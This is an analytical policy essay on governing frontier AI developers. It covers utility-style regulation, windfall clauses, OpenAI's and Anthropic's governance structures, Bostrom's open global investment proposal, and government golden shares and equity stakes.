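Goldstein and Salib rely most on the low cost of catching up. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which was much better than OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023. DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million, against more than $100 million for GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better techniques halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. Capability also follows a power law, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute. A follower can therefore get close to the leader with a fraction of its spending. Goldstein and Salib argue by comparison that no railroad could have kept a monopoly for long if the cost of laying track had halved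 every eight months.

Being close to the leader may not be enough, though. A model that is slightly better at finding software flaws might find the one that gives access to a bank. Falling costs also help the leader, which is why Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, considers open models less of a threat to frontier companies than they appear. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents. Customers who wanted o3's performance at a low price could stay with OpenAI.

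The argument also assumes that followers can find out how the leader built its model. Critics have pointed out that DeepSeek's $5 million cost figure excludes the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib respond that now that the research exists, anyone can repeat the result for about the same price. This is true of V3 because DeepSeek published its methods. Their main example of successful entry also relied on published research. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google using the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google's researchers had published in 2017. But by 2023 OpenAI was withholding GPT-4's size, hardware and training method.

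Followers can also learn by hiring the leader's staff or by training their own models on answers from the leader's products. But if the leader used its best model only internally, followers would have no answers from it to train on, and if AI did most of the leader's research, fewer employees would have knowledge useful to a competitor. Followers have generally been able to keep up cheaply since 2023, but this may not continue if the leader stops publishing its research and selling its products.

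Firms behind the leader also need compute. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models alone can restore competition, because companies that build on them still depend on a few cloud providers. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, but agree that those markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. The case for utility rules is therefore stronger for cloud computing than for models.

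### Profit as a reward for innovation

Goldstein and Salib think that even if AI did become a natural monopoly, the best response might be to do nothing for now. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's account, in which companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them trying but can still profit from success. Patents, which are temporary monopolies, work on the same principle. The leading AI developers earn high profits for a few months until followers catch up, and then they have to invent something else.

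Critics of utility regulation think it would be "a disaster for AI", because a regulator would have to decide which improvements were worth paying for. Even leading researchers disagree about what will work, so these critics think the only way to find out is to let several companies invest heavily in different approaches, most of which will fail.

The argument from innovation seems right for the market of December 2026, in which three developers are close together, but it is much less convincing if one firm has a decisive lead. A leader whom nobody can catch keeps the reward indefinitely, unlike a patent holder, whose protection expires on a fixed date. The argument from innovation therefore fails if the argument about cheap followers fails.

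Goldstein and Salib also say that competition does not determine who holds power. They imagine that in 2045 four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1% as profit. The companies have no power over prices but are still "immensely powerful". Goldstein and Salib favor more public control over decisions that put society at risk, and would rely on ordinary regulation and taxes to provide it.

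### What each tool would require of a developer

**Licensing.** *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief by Sitaraman and Narechania, explains that Congress has limited entry to some industries for safety, as with nuclear power plants, and to others because competition was wasteful. Railroads, for example, built competing lines at great expense and then went bankrupt or merged. A regulator could require AI developers to have a license to train or release a model above some threshold, with security measures and inspections as conditions. The danger is that licensing keeps out newcomers and so helps create the monopoly. Hadfield (2026) discusses registration, a lighter measure that would at least let a government know that a model existed.

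An equal-access rule would require a developer to publish its prices and offer every customer the same terms as its own products. Google, for example, would have to give a rival assistant the same version of Gemini that its own app gets, at the same speed and price. Regulators would find this rule hard to enforce because a developer can delay a customer's access to a new version or slow the model's answers, and customers who depend on the developer may be afraid to complain.

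Equal access can also conflict with safety. A strict equal-access rule would have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos to anyone who could pay, including criminals who wanted to use it to attack software. A workable rule would need an exception for dangerous capabilities, and preferably someone outside the company would decide when the exception applied.

Under price control, a regulator would set the developer's prices, or its total revenue, at a level that covers its costs and gives investors a reasonable return. Equal-access rules often need some price control, because a company can exclude a customer by charging more than the customer can pay.

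**Structural separation.** The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, to keep them from favoring their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it, so Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini. They prefer separation to equal access because it is easier to enforce. A regulator only has to check which businesses a company owns. They accept that some integration, such as designing chips and data centers together, may have technical benefits.

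Under a **public option**, the government would offer computing or models alongside private companies, much as it runs public schools alongside private ones. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public developer could compete at the frontier, because it would need the same scarce chips and engineers as private companies. Meta was rumored to be offering some engineers $100 million, and a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A smaller public cloud could still help researchers and new companies. Goldstein and Salib would support a state-run laboratory with a specific goal that the market neglects.

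Goldstein and Salib object that these tools cannot all be appropriate at once, because price control manages a monopoly while separation and public options try to create competition. This would be a serious problem if a government applied all of them to the same business, but it could regulate cloud computing as a utility and leave model developers to compete. McNish (2026), in the *Vermont Law Review*, proposes a five-part test for when to regulate a service as a natural monopoly, and uses it to decide where separation, equal access and antitrust law should each apply.

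### Setting a price while costs collapse

The traditional way to control a utility's prices is rate-of-return regulation. The regulator calculates how much revenue the company may collect:

Allowed revenue = operating cost + (permitted return × capital)

Take the typical one-gigawatt data center, which has $38 billion of capital and costs $0.9 billion a year to run. With a permitted return of 10%, the owner may collect $0.9 billion plus $3.8 billion, or $4.7 billion a year. If the data center answers 470 billion queries, the regulated price is one cent per query. (A real calculation would add depreciation to the operating cost. For AI chips, which go out of date within a few years, this would probably be the largest item.)

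Setting rates based on a firm's costs works tolerably well for a water company, whose costs change slowly. But *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, 54 times as fast as the price of electricity fell in the century up to 1973. An American utility commission often takes most of a year to decide on new rates, so the rates it set for an AI firm could be well out of date by the time they took effect.

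Suppose better software lets the same data center answer 13 times as many queries of the same quality, and demand grows to match. If the regulator keeps the price at one cent, revenue rises to about $61 billion and the owner earns a return of roughly 158%. Suppose instead the regulator foresees the improvement and cuts the price to a thirteenth of a cent, but demand does not grow. Revenue is then about $0.36 billion, which does not cover the operating cost. One data center would not usually see the whole improvement, since some of it comes from newer chips, but an error of a few months could still be very expensive for either customers or the company.

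It is also unclear what unit the regulator should price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the same market in three ways over 2025 and 2026. The posted prices of the same models fell by about 10% a year. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by about half. The cost to a buyer of completing a task stopped falling, because newer models work through a problem at length and use more tokens, the small pieces of text developers charge for. Roodman and Bye find a much faster decline, partly because they look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Capping the price per token might therefore do little to lower what a customer pays for a completed task.

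From 1984, Britain instead required its telephone company to cut prices by a fixed percentage each year relative to inflation. The equivalent for AI would be a cut of about 92% a year at Epoch AI's estimated pace, but no regulator could know whether that pace would continue.

Rate-of-return regulation could also strengthen the leader. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a utility will buy too much capital if its permitted return is higher than its cost of financing. Most of an AI developer's capital is compute, so the rule would reward the leader for expanding the resource that keeps it ahead. Regulators also often deny a return on assets that are not "used and useful" to customers. If they treated failed training runs this way, the developer would earn nothing on the risky bets that Goldstein and Salib want it to make.

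### A model with no customers

Utility duties normally apply to a service that a company offers to the public. A firm that uses its best model only for its own research offers no such service, so it has no price for a regulator to control and no customers to treat equally. Narechania and Sitaraman note that developers can choose whether to make a model available.

A legislature could try to close this gap by treating Firm A's research division as a customer. The equal-access rule would then require the firm to offer the model to rival developers on the same terms as the division. This would target Firm A's lead directly, but it would also spread any dangerous capabilities to every buyer. Firm A would probably sue, arguing that the order was a taking, a government seizure of property that requires compensation.

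Price control, the best-known part of utility regulation, would do nothing to stop Firm A from controlling transformative AI. Licensing is more promising because a license can apply when training starts, whether or not the developer sells the model. Structural separation could also help. If Firm A had to rent its compute from an independent cloud company, that company could tell a regulator how much compute Firm A was using, and an equal-access rule would let competitors rent from the same company. A public option would not depend on Firm A's cooperation, although its models would presumably be worse.

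### Rules in force by December 2026

No legislature or regulator appears to have imposed price controls or a duty to serve all comers on a frontier developer. Proposals for such rules come mostly from academics and advocacy groups. Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, has called for publicly built AI, a specialist digital regulator and utility-style rules for cloud computing. Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* recommends applying the lessons of railroad and telephone regulation to AI.

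The EU has gone furthest in regulating cloud providers. Since September 2025 its Data Act has required them to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. This is an interoperability rule, like the one that lets people keep their phone number when they change companies. The EU's AI Act regulates the safety and documentation of large models, but not their prices or who may use them.

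Public options exist on a small scale. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of a national AI research resource in 2024, partly with computing power that private companies contributed. A 2025 California law set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Both are far too small to compete with a frontier developer.

In the United States, stronger rules would almost certainly need a new act of Congress. The Federal Communications Commission tried to impose equal-treatment duties on internet providers under the Communications Act of 1934, but a federal appeals court struck down the rules in January 2025. An agency that tried to regulate AI models as a utility under the same law would have an even weaker case.

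## Windfall clauses, profit caps and wide shareholding

A company can also bind itself by signing a contract to give away future profits, writing limits into its charter, or selling voting shares to people outside its founders' circle. Supporters of this approach want AI developers to stay private, partly because courts already know how to apply contract and company law. A company can make these commitments without a majority in Congress, and they can benefit people in countries that have no power to tax it. Some of these arrangements share money with outsiders, and others share control. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit sharing as only one of several meanings of democratizing AI.

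### How a windfall clause works

Bostrom suggested the windfall clause in *Superintelligence*. A company would promise to distribute to all of humanity any annual profits above a very large sum, such as a trillion dollars. Signing would cost almost nothing, because hardly any company would ever earn that much. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) works out how such a contract could operate.

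The contract is between a signatory, which is a company that builds or uses AI, and a distributor, which is an organization that receives the money and spends it for the common good. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the distributor's design open, but they suggest that the public could elect some of its managers or that individuals could sue over mismanagement.

The amount owed depends on the company's pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, which is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. This keeps the threshold high as the economy grows. The illustrative brackets work like those of an income tax:

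| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in that bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profits.

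Small early payments under the 1% bracket would get the distributor working and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach this bracket. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the bracket starts at about $120 billion, and Google's parent Alphabet earned more than that before tax in 2025. If Alphabet had signed, it would already owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

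Profit is an awkward trigger if the worry is a single firm's power, because a company that spends all its income on research reports no profit. Firm A, which uses its best model only to design the next one, could have a decisive lead and owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using stock market value as the trigger, which is harder to understate, but a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. They also acknowledge that the clause "distributes windfall profits from AI but does not distribute control of it".

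### Why directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the duty of a Delaware company's directors to act in its interests need not rule out giving away $488 billion a year, because courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. Delaware courts mostly defer to directors on gifts to charity, which can bring goodwill, but require the gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, the courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10% of taxable income.

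Stock options work in a similar way. In 2005 investors valued Facebook at $100 million. Later that year the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him a gain of more than $5.3 billion. The options were worth little when the board granted them, whereas $5.3 billion in pay would have been absurd for the head of a $100 million company.

O’Keefe and colleagues estimate what the clause would have cost a company that signed in 2019. They assume a 1% chance that the company reaches the profits in the example by 2060 and then owes $488 billion every year. After discounting future payments by 10% a year, they arrive at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion, which does not much affect the argument.)

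The argument weakens as the windfall gets closer. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same sums starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion, which a board could hardly describe as an ordinary gift. OpenAI and Anthropic have somewhat more freedom than most, because both are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

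### Whether competitors would join

A company might also refuse to sign a windfall clause because its rivals have not. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to examine when competing firms would gain by signing.

In their model, each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins the race. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. A number *e* measures how much firms dislike losing to a rival, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If the firms know one another's capabilities and the leader's advantage is Δ, the winner chooses:

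Safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

A firm with a small lead therefore cuts corners, while a firm with a large lead can afford full precautions.

Now suppose the firms agree that the winner will give a share *τ* of the prize to good causes. Winning is worth less, so the firms compete less fiercely. Let *d* measure how much they dislike the money going to those causes, on the same scale as *e*. The clause has the same effect on safety as reducing *e* to:

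*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

With a lead of 0.2, an *e* of 0.5 and no clause, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, safety rises to 0.72 and the chance of disaster falls to 28%. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, counting the value it places on the good causes, and the loser's rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from signing a windfall clause under a wide range of assumptions, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. In their version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm puts itself at a disadvantage by signing first. They also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

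That last conclusion looks too optimistic. A firm with a lead of at least *e* already chooses full safety, so the clause only costs it money. Bova and colleagues note this case but say little about how common it is. In their main example, two firms have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and *e* is 0.5. The leader is far enough ahead to prefer no clause about 56% of the time.

The safety gain also depends on the size of the pledge. The brackets in the worked example take about 10% of profits, and in the model a 10% pledge would raise safety only from 0.40 to about 0.44. The model assumes that the winner pays what it promised.

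### Whether a court could make the winner pay

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted this in a 2020 critique. Leike imagined a signatory that earns $11 trillion in one year and could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for that year alone. The people drafting the clause, long before any windfall, might have $10 million. The company could outspend them by a million to one, and Leike knew of no legal system that had faced such an imbalance. In the "McLibel" case, two campaigners with about £30,000 faced McDonald's, which allegedly spent several million dollars. McDonald's outspent them by less than a thousand to one and still won, although the judge upheld some of the campaigners' claims.

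Leike's figures fit Bostrom's original version, in which everything above $1 trillion goes to humanity. Under the illustrative brackets, and at today's world output, the same company would owe about $2 trillion, which would still give it ample reason to contest the obligation in court.

Replying to Leike's online critique, one reader argued that once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, spending another billion dollars on the case probably changes little. O'Keefe agreed, and also thought that good drafting would help. The contract could name a single recipient with a strong reason to sue, make the company pay that recipient's legal fees, and borrow the terms that lenders use to keep debtors from hiding assets or moving abroad. O'Keefe's preferred solution was to turn the obligation into a financial security.

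These replies work best once the company has made its profits, because the recipient can then sue for a definite sum. A company that broke the contract earlier would be harder to deal with. It might sell its most promising technology to a firm that has not signed, perhaps in exchange for shares that it passes to its own shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the sale price would count as profit under the clause. But that price might be low if few people yet understood what the technology could do.

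English law offers weak remedies for such a breach. A court would have to value the lost chance of a future windfall, and it awards nothing for a chance it considers too speculative. A judge might well think this of a claim that a piece of software will soon earn 1% of world output. The recipient could instead ask for specific performance, an order to carry out the contract. English courts normally refuse this if the promise was a pure gift, if money would be adequate compensation, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent buyer.

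A company in this position may find it cheaper to break its promise than to keep it. The drafters could make the promise more likely to be enforced by having the recipient give something in return. They could also have the company promise a unique class of shares, which a court is more likely to order it to hand over. Other common-law countries have broadly similar rules, so choosing a different court would probably not solve the problem.

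O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the rule of law might fail altogether, since a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten officials. They suggest, among other things, giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. This is sensible, but it depends on the company handing over the AI.

### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

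No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, came closest in 2019, when it created a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap determined how profits were shared, while the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm.

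OpenAI dropped its profit cap after six years, before the cap had produced any money for the nonprofit. Investors were a large part of the reason. SoftBank had agreed to invest $40 billion, but half of that depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap. OpenAI had also wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, resisted this.

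The October 2025 compromise kept the nonprofit in control and removed the limit on returns. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received almost everything in the most extreme outcomes but perhaps nothing in merely good ones. It now has roughly a quarter of the company's value in either case, and somewhat more if the warrant pays out. The old arrangement was better suited to transformative AI, but investors would probably have tried to change it as their returns approached the cap.

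The Foundation has the formal power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the newspaper that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because nobody had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. The two boards also overlap. The settlement requires only two of the Foundation's directors to be people who do not sit on the company's board, and it gave OpenAI a year to find them.

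Weissman's criticism is slightly unfair, because the nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and used it in November 2023. But nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days.

Outsiders have few ways to enforce OpenAI's commitments. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued for $150 billion over the company's change of structure, but a jury rejected the claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general of California and Delaware are in a stronger position. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that keeps the nonprofit in control, and made similar commitments to Delaware. Enforcement of the best-known private commitment in AI therefore depends mostly on two state governments.

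### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has never capped its investors' returns. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has some control over the company, mainly through the power to elect directors, but no significant claim on profits. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the position in early October, shortly before the company's stock market listing. The Trust owned a single special share, which let it elect four of the seven directors. Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock had elected one director. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant, so its directors held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. For the time being, the Trust did not have a working majority.

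The Trust can veto the conversion of its special share into an ordinary one. Its known powers do not include a direct veto over the release of a model, so it would have to block a release through the directors it elects. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs them is not public. loops presumes that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

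The listing gave the founders a stronger position. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for companies going public, on October 26. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special Class F share, and that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust would take charge only after enough founders had left. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to provide good corporate governance but does not regard it as an AI safety body.

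The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than the Trust, since it appoints the whole board, can block a release and owns a large block of shares. The Trust is probably more independent of management. Neither looks able to overrule a chief executive who has the staff's support, and a firm with a decisive lead might well have such a chief executive.

Public shareholders add further pressure, which may not favor caution. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is likely to ask investors for patience in its first years as a public company while it spends billions. Shareholders, but not customers or the general public, can also sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. In a listed Delaware company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, a threshold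 many investors would meet.

### Open global investment

Bostrom's more recent proposal, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), relies much more heavily on shareholders. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. The companies' boards would be stronger than usual, meeting more often and having their own resources for oversight. The host government would set the rules and could still ban a dangerous product or halt development, but it would promise not to seize the companies or tax away their value.

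Wide ownership would spread the profits. It would also give influential people in many countries a reason to defend the company's property rights, and give rival states less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom argues that existing company law is better tested than any new institution, and quicker to use than a treaty creating an Intelsat-style consortium of governments.

Bostrom compares the model with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Global stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any would score about 0.96. Open investment is therefore slightly less unequal on this measure. The comparison is more convincing for money than for control, because a poor American can vote for the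 government that runs a public project but cannot vote in a company without owning shares.

Shareholders might not get much control either. In Bostrom's example, all shares earn the same profits, but Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The other two classes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders and other key parties. If founders held 1% of all shares as Class C and the public held the rest as Class A, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely. But founders already have special voting rights at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, so perhaps the most likely result is a company that shares its profits widely but leaves control with a few people.

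To protect against expropriation, Bostrom suggests placing data centers and model weights in several countries and writing the host government's promises into treaties. Foreign governments could even hold cryptographic keys, and the data centers would shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. These measures would reassure foreign investors, but they would also make it harder for the host government to enforce the law against a company that had become too powerful, because the government could no longer be sure of seizing the weights or keeping the data centers running.

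Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very rapidly. The company and the government would then need to work together much more closely than usual, for example through officials based inside the company. That might solve the speed problem, but it would make the government's promise to leave the company alone less believable.

### One company or several

The multi-company version of open global investment is close to the situation in December 2026. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet, and Anthropic's listing has widened access further. Competition limits what each company can do alone, and investors who do not know which company will win can buy shares in all of them. Governments would mainly need to encourage foreign ownership and give firmer assurances about property rights.

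In the one-company version, the government would choose which company wins. It could subsidize that company, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and waive antitrust law so that it could buy those competitors. The argument for this is that a developer with a large lead could stop for months to test new safeguards when its models become dangerous, while one with competitors close behind may not dare to pause. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

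The difference between them matters more than Bostrom's neutrality suggests. The one-company version would deliberately create the decisive lead that most of the other instruments are meant to prevent. It would then depend on shareholders, directors and the host government to restrain the company. Shareholders may be the weakest of these checks, because they would profit from the company's monopoly. Many would also hold their shares through large asset managers, three of which (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies.

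Bostrom concedes several other weaknesses. People in poor countries would own very little unless governments or charities bought shares for them. Most of the tax revenue would go to the host country. The United States might also restrict sales of the best systems to foreigners, so a country such as China would probably keep building its own even if its citizens owned a large part of the American company. Bostrom answers that a purely American government project or a closely held private company would offer foreigners even less. That is probably true of their share of the profits, but whether it is true of control depends on whether foreigners could buy shares with enough votes to influence the company's decisions.

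## Golden shares and public ownership stakes

Investors in Bostrom's scheme would buy whatever votes the company chose to sell. A government has more bargaining power and can ask for rights that ordinary shareholders don't get. Since 2025 the United States has acquired shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms, and in 2026 both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed acquiring shares in AI developers.

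### Four ways to hold power inside a company

The simplest arrangement is a passive stake. The government owns shares and collects any dividends, but promises to vote as the board recommends, so it has almost no say in what the company does.

A government with a voting stake can vote as it likes, but its power to block a decision depends on the size of the stake. Half the votes can block almost anything that needs shareholders' approval, while 5% can block nothing if the founders hold a majority. Shareholders vote on few matters, mainly the election of directors, mergers and changes to the charter. The board and the executives decide whether to train or release a model.

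A board seat lets the government's appointee see the board's papers, question the chief executive and vote on the company's largest decisions. But one director among nine can't win a vote alone. Under Delaware law, even a government appointee owes loyalty to the company and all its shareholders.

A golden share lets its holder veto a specified list of company decisions. The holder cannot block decisions that are not on the list, and usually cannot make the company do anything. Britain introduced golden shares in the 1980s to keep some control over companies it was privatizing.

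### The US Steel golden share

In June 2025 the US government obtained what appears to be its first golden share, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act. If a purchase threatens national security, CFIUS can attach conditions and the president can prohibit it.

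President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review in April, which *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) describes as the first time a president had reopened a case that a predecessor had closed. On June 13 Trump allowed the purchase on the condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and it closed five days later. *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism* (Hult, 2025) reports that Nippon's Eiji Hashimoto said the golden share was the company's own idea and that Nippon kept enough freedom to manage the business.

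The full agreement is secret, but the companies have disclosed its main terms. As Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, explain, the government can appoint and remove one independent director. It can also block U.S. Steel from:

- reducing the investment that Nippon promised, about $11 billion by 2028
- changing its name, moving its headquarters or reincorporating abroad
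- transferring production or jobs out of the United States
- making material acquisitions of competing American businesses
- taking certain decisions on closing or idling American plants, and on trade, labor and foreign sourcing

The US Steel share pays no dividend, has no other voting rights and never expires, and the government cannot transfer it. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*, which draws on the company's revised charter, reports that the share also carries a veto over mergers. The charter makes any act without the required consent void from the start. This is a stronger remedy than damages, because a court would treat a forbidden merger as though it had never happened.

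U.S. Steel's charter gives the golden share's vetoes to Donald J. Trump by name, or to his designee, for as long as he is president. *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the vetoes pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. The White House told the Associated Press that the share belongs to "whoever the president is", which does not match the charter's wording. Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) delegates the vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appoints David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, as the government's director.

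The golden share had already changed one decision by then. In September 2025, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, putting about 800 jobs at risk, but it reversed the decision the same month. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, describes this as a use of the veto. The White House, as quoted by TTNews, said it relied on "the threat" of a veto.

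The Harvard comment defends the golden share on two grounds. Courts would probably uphold it, because Section 721 does not let them review a president's finding that a purchase threatens national security. It is also more flexible than a fixed set of conditions, since the company can try to persuade the government each time a decision comes up.

But the comment also acknowledges that the government can get a golden share this way only if the company consents, and Section 721 applies only to foreign investment. Cooley and colleagues seem to exaggerate, at least for AI, when they warn that the precedent lets CFIUS "effectively nationalize any U.S. business" with a conceivable link to national security. Nobody abroad is trying to buy OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. CFIUS can review a smaller foreign investment that comes with a board seat or access to technical secrets, but a developer could avoid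 its conditions by refusing the investment.

### Intel's passive shareholder

The U.S. government's deal with the chipmaker Intel gave the government a large financial interest in the company but hardly any power over it. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion for up to 433 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. Intel was already due to receive this money as grants, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022.

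According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals except in a few cases, such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. Intel also announced that the government would have no board seat or right to information.

One part of the deal does restrain Intel. The government received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry (its chip-manufacturing business) falls below 51% before the warrants expire in 2030. Intel's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records a sale of new shares at $95 each in August 2026. At that price, letting its stake fall below 51% would have given the government a gain of about $18 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Intel can still sell, but the penalty grows with the share price, and the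 government does not have to prove damage in court.

The same share price would make the full 9.9% stake worth about $41 billion, which helps explain why the administration wants more deals like it. The deal's legal basis is uncertain, however, and Intel warned its investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration might decide it was unauthorized.

### OpenAI's 5% and Trump's partnership

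In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. By July, Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the US government 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, a person familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary. One idea was to put the shares into "Trump accounts", government-backed savings accounts for children.

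Trump had been talking about something similar since early June. He told reporters that AI companies could give "pieces" to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. The headline of Hale (2026), *'It would make 'em rich'*, quotes another of his remarks on the subject. Trump wants the companies to hand over shares voluntarily, but said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*.

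Even a gift of shares would probably need an act of Congress. *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* (2026), from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, explains that Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and set rules for selling them and spending the proceeds. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but an executive order cannot create one, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. OpenAI and the administration do not appear to have reached an agreement by early December 2026.

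A 5% public stake would give the public some money but almost no control. In a company worth $3 trillion, it would be worth $150 billion, or roughly $440 per American. At OpenAI, it would not elect any directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board. At Anthropic, the founders' special share would outweigh it.

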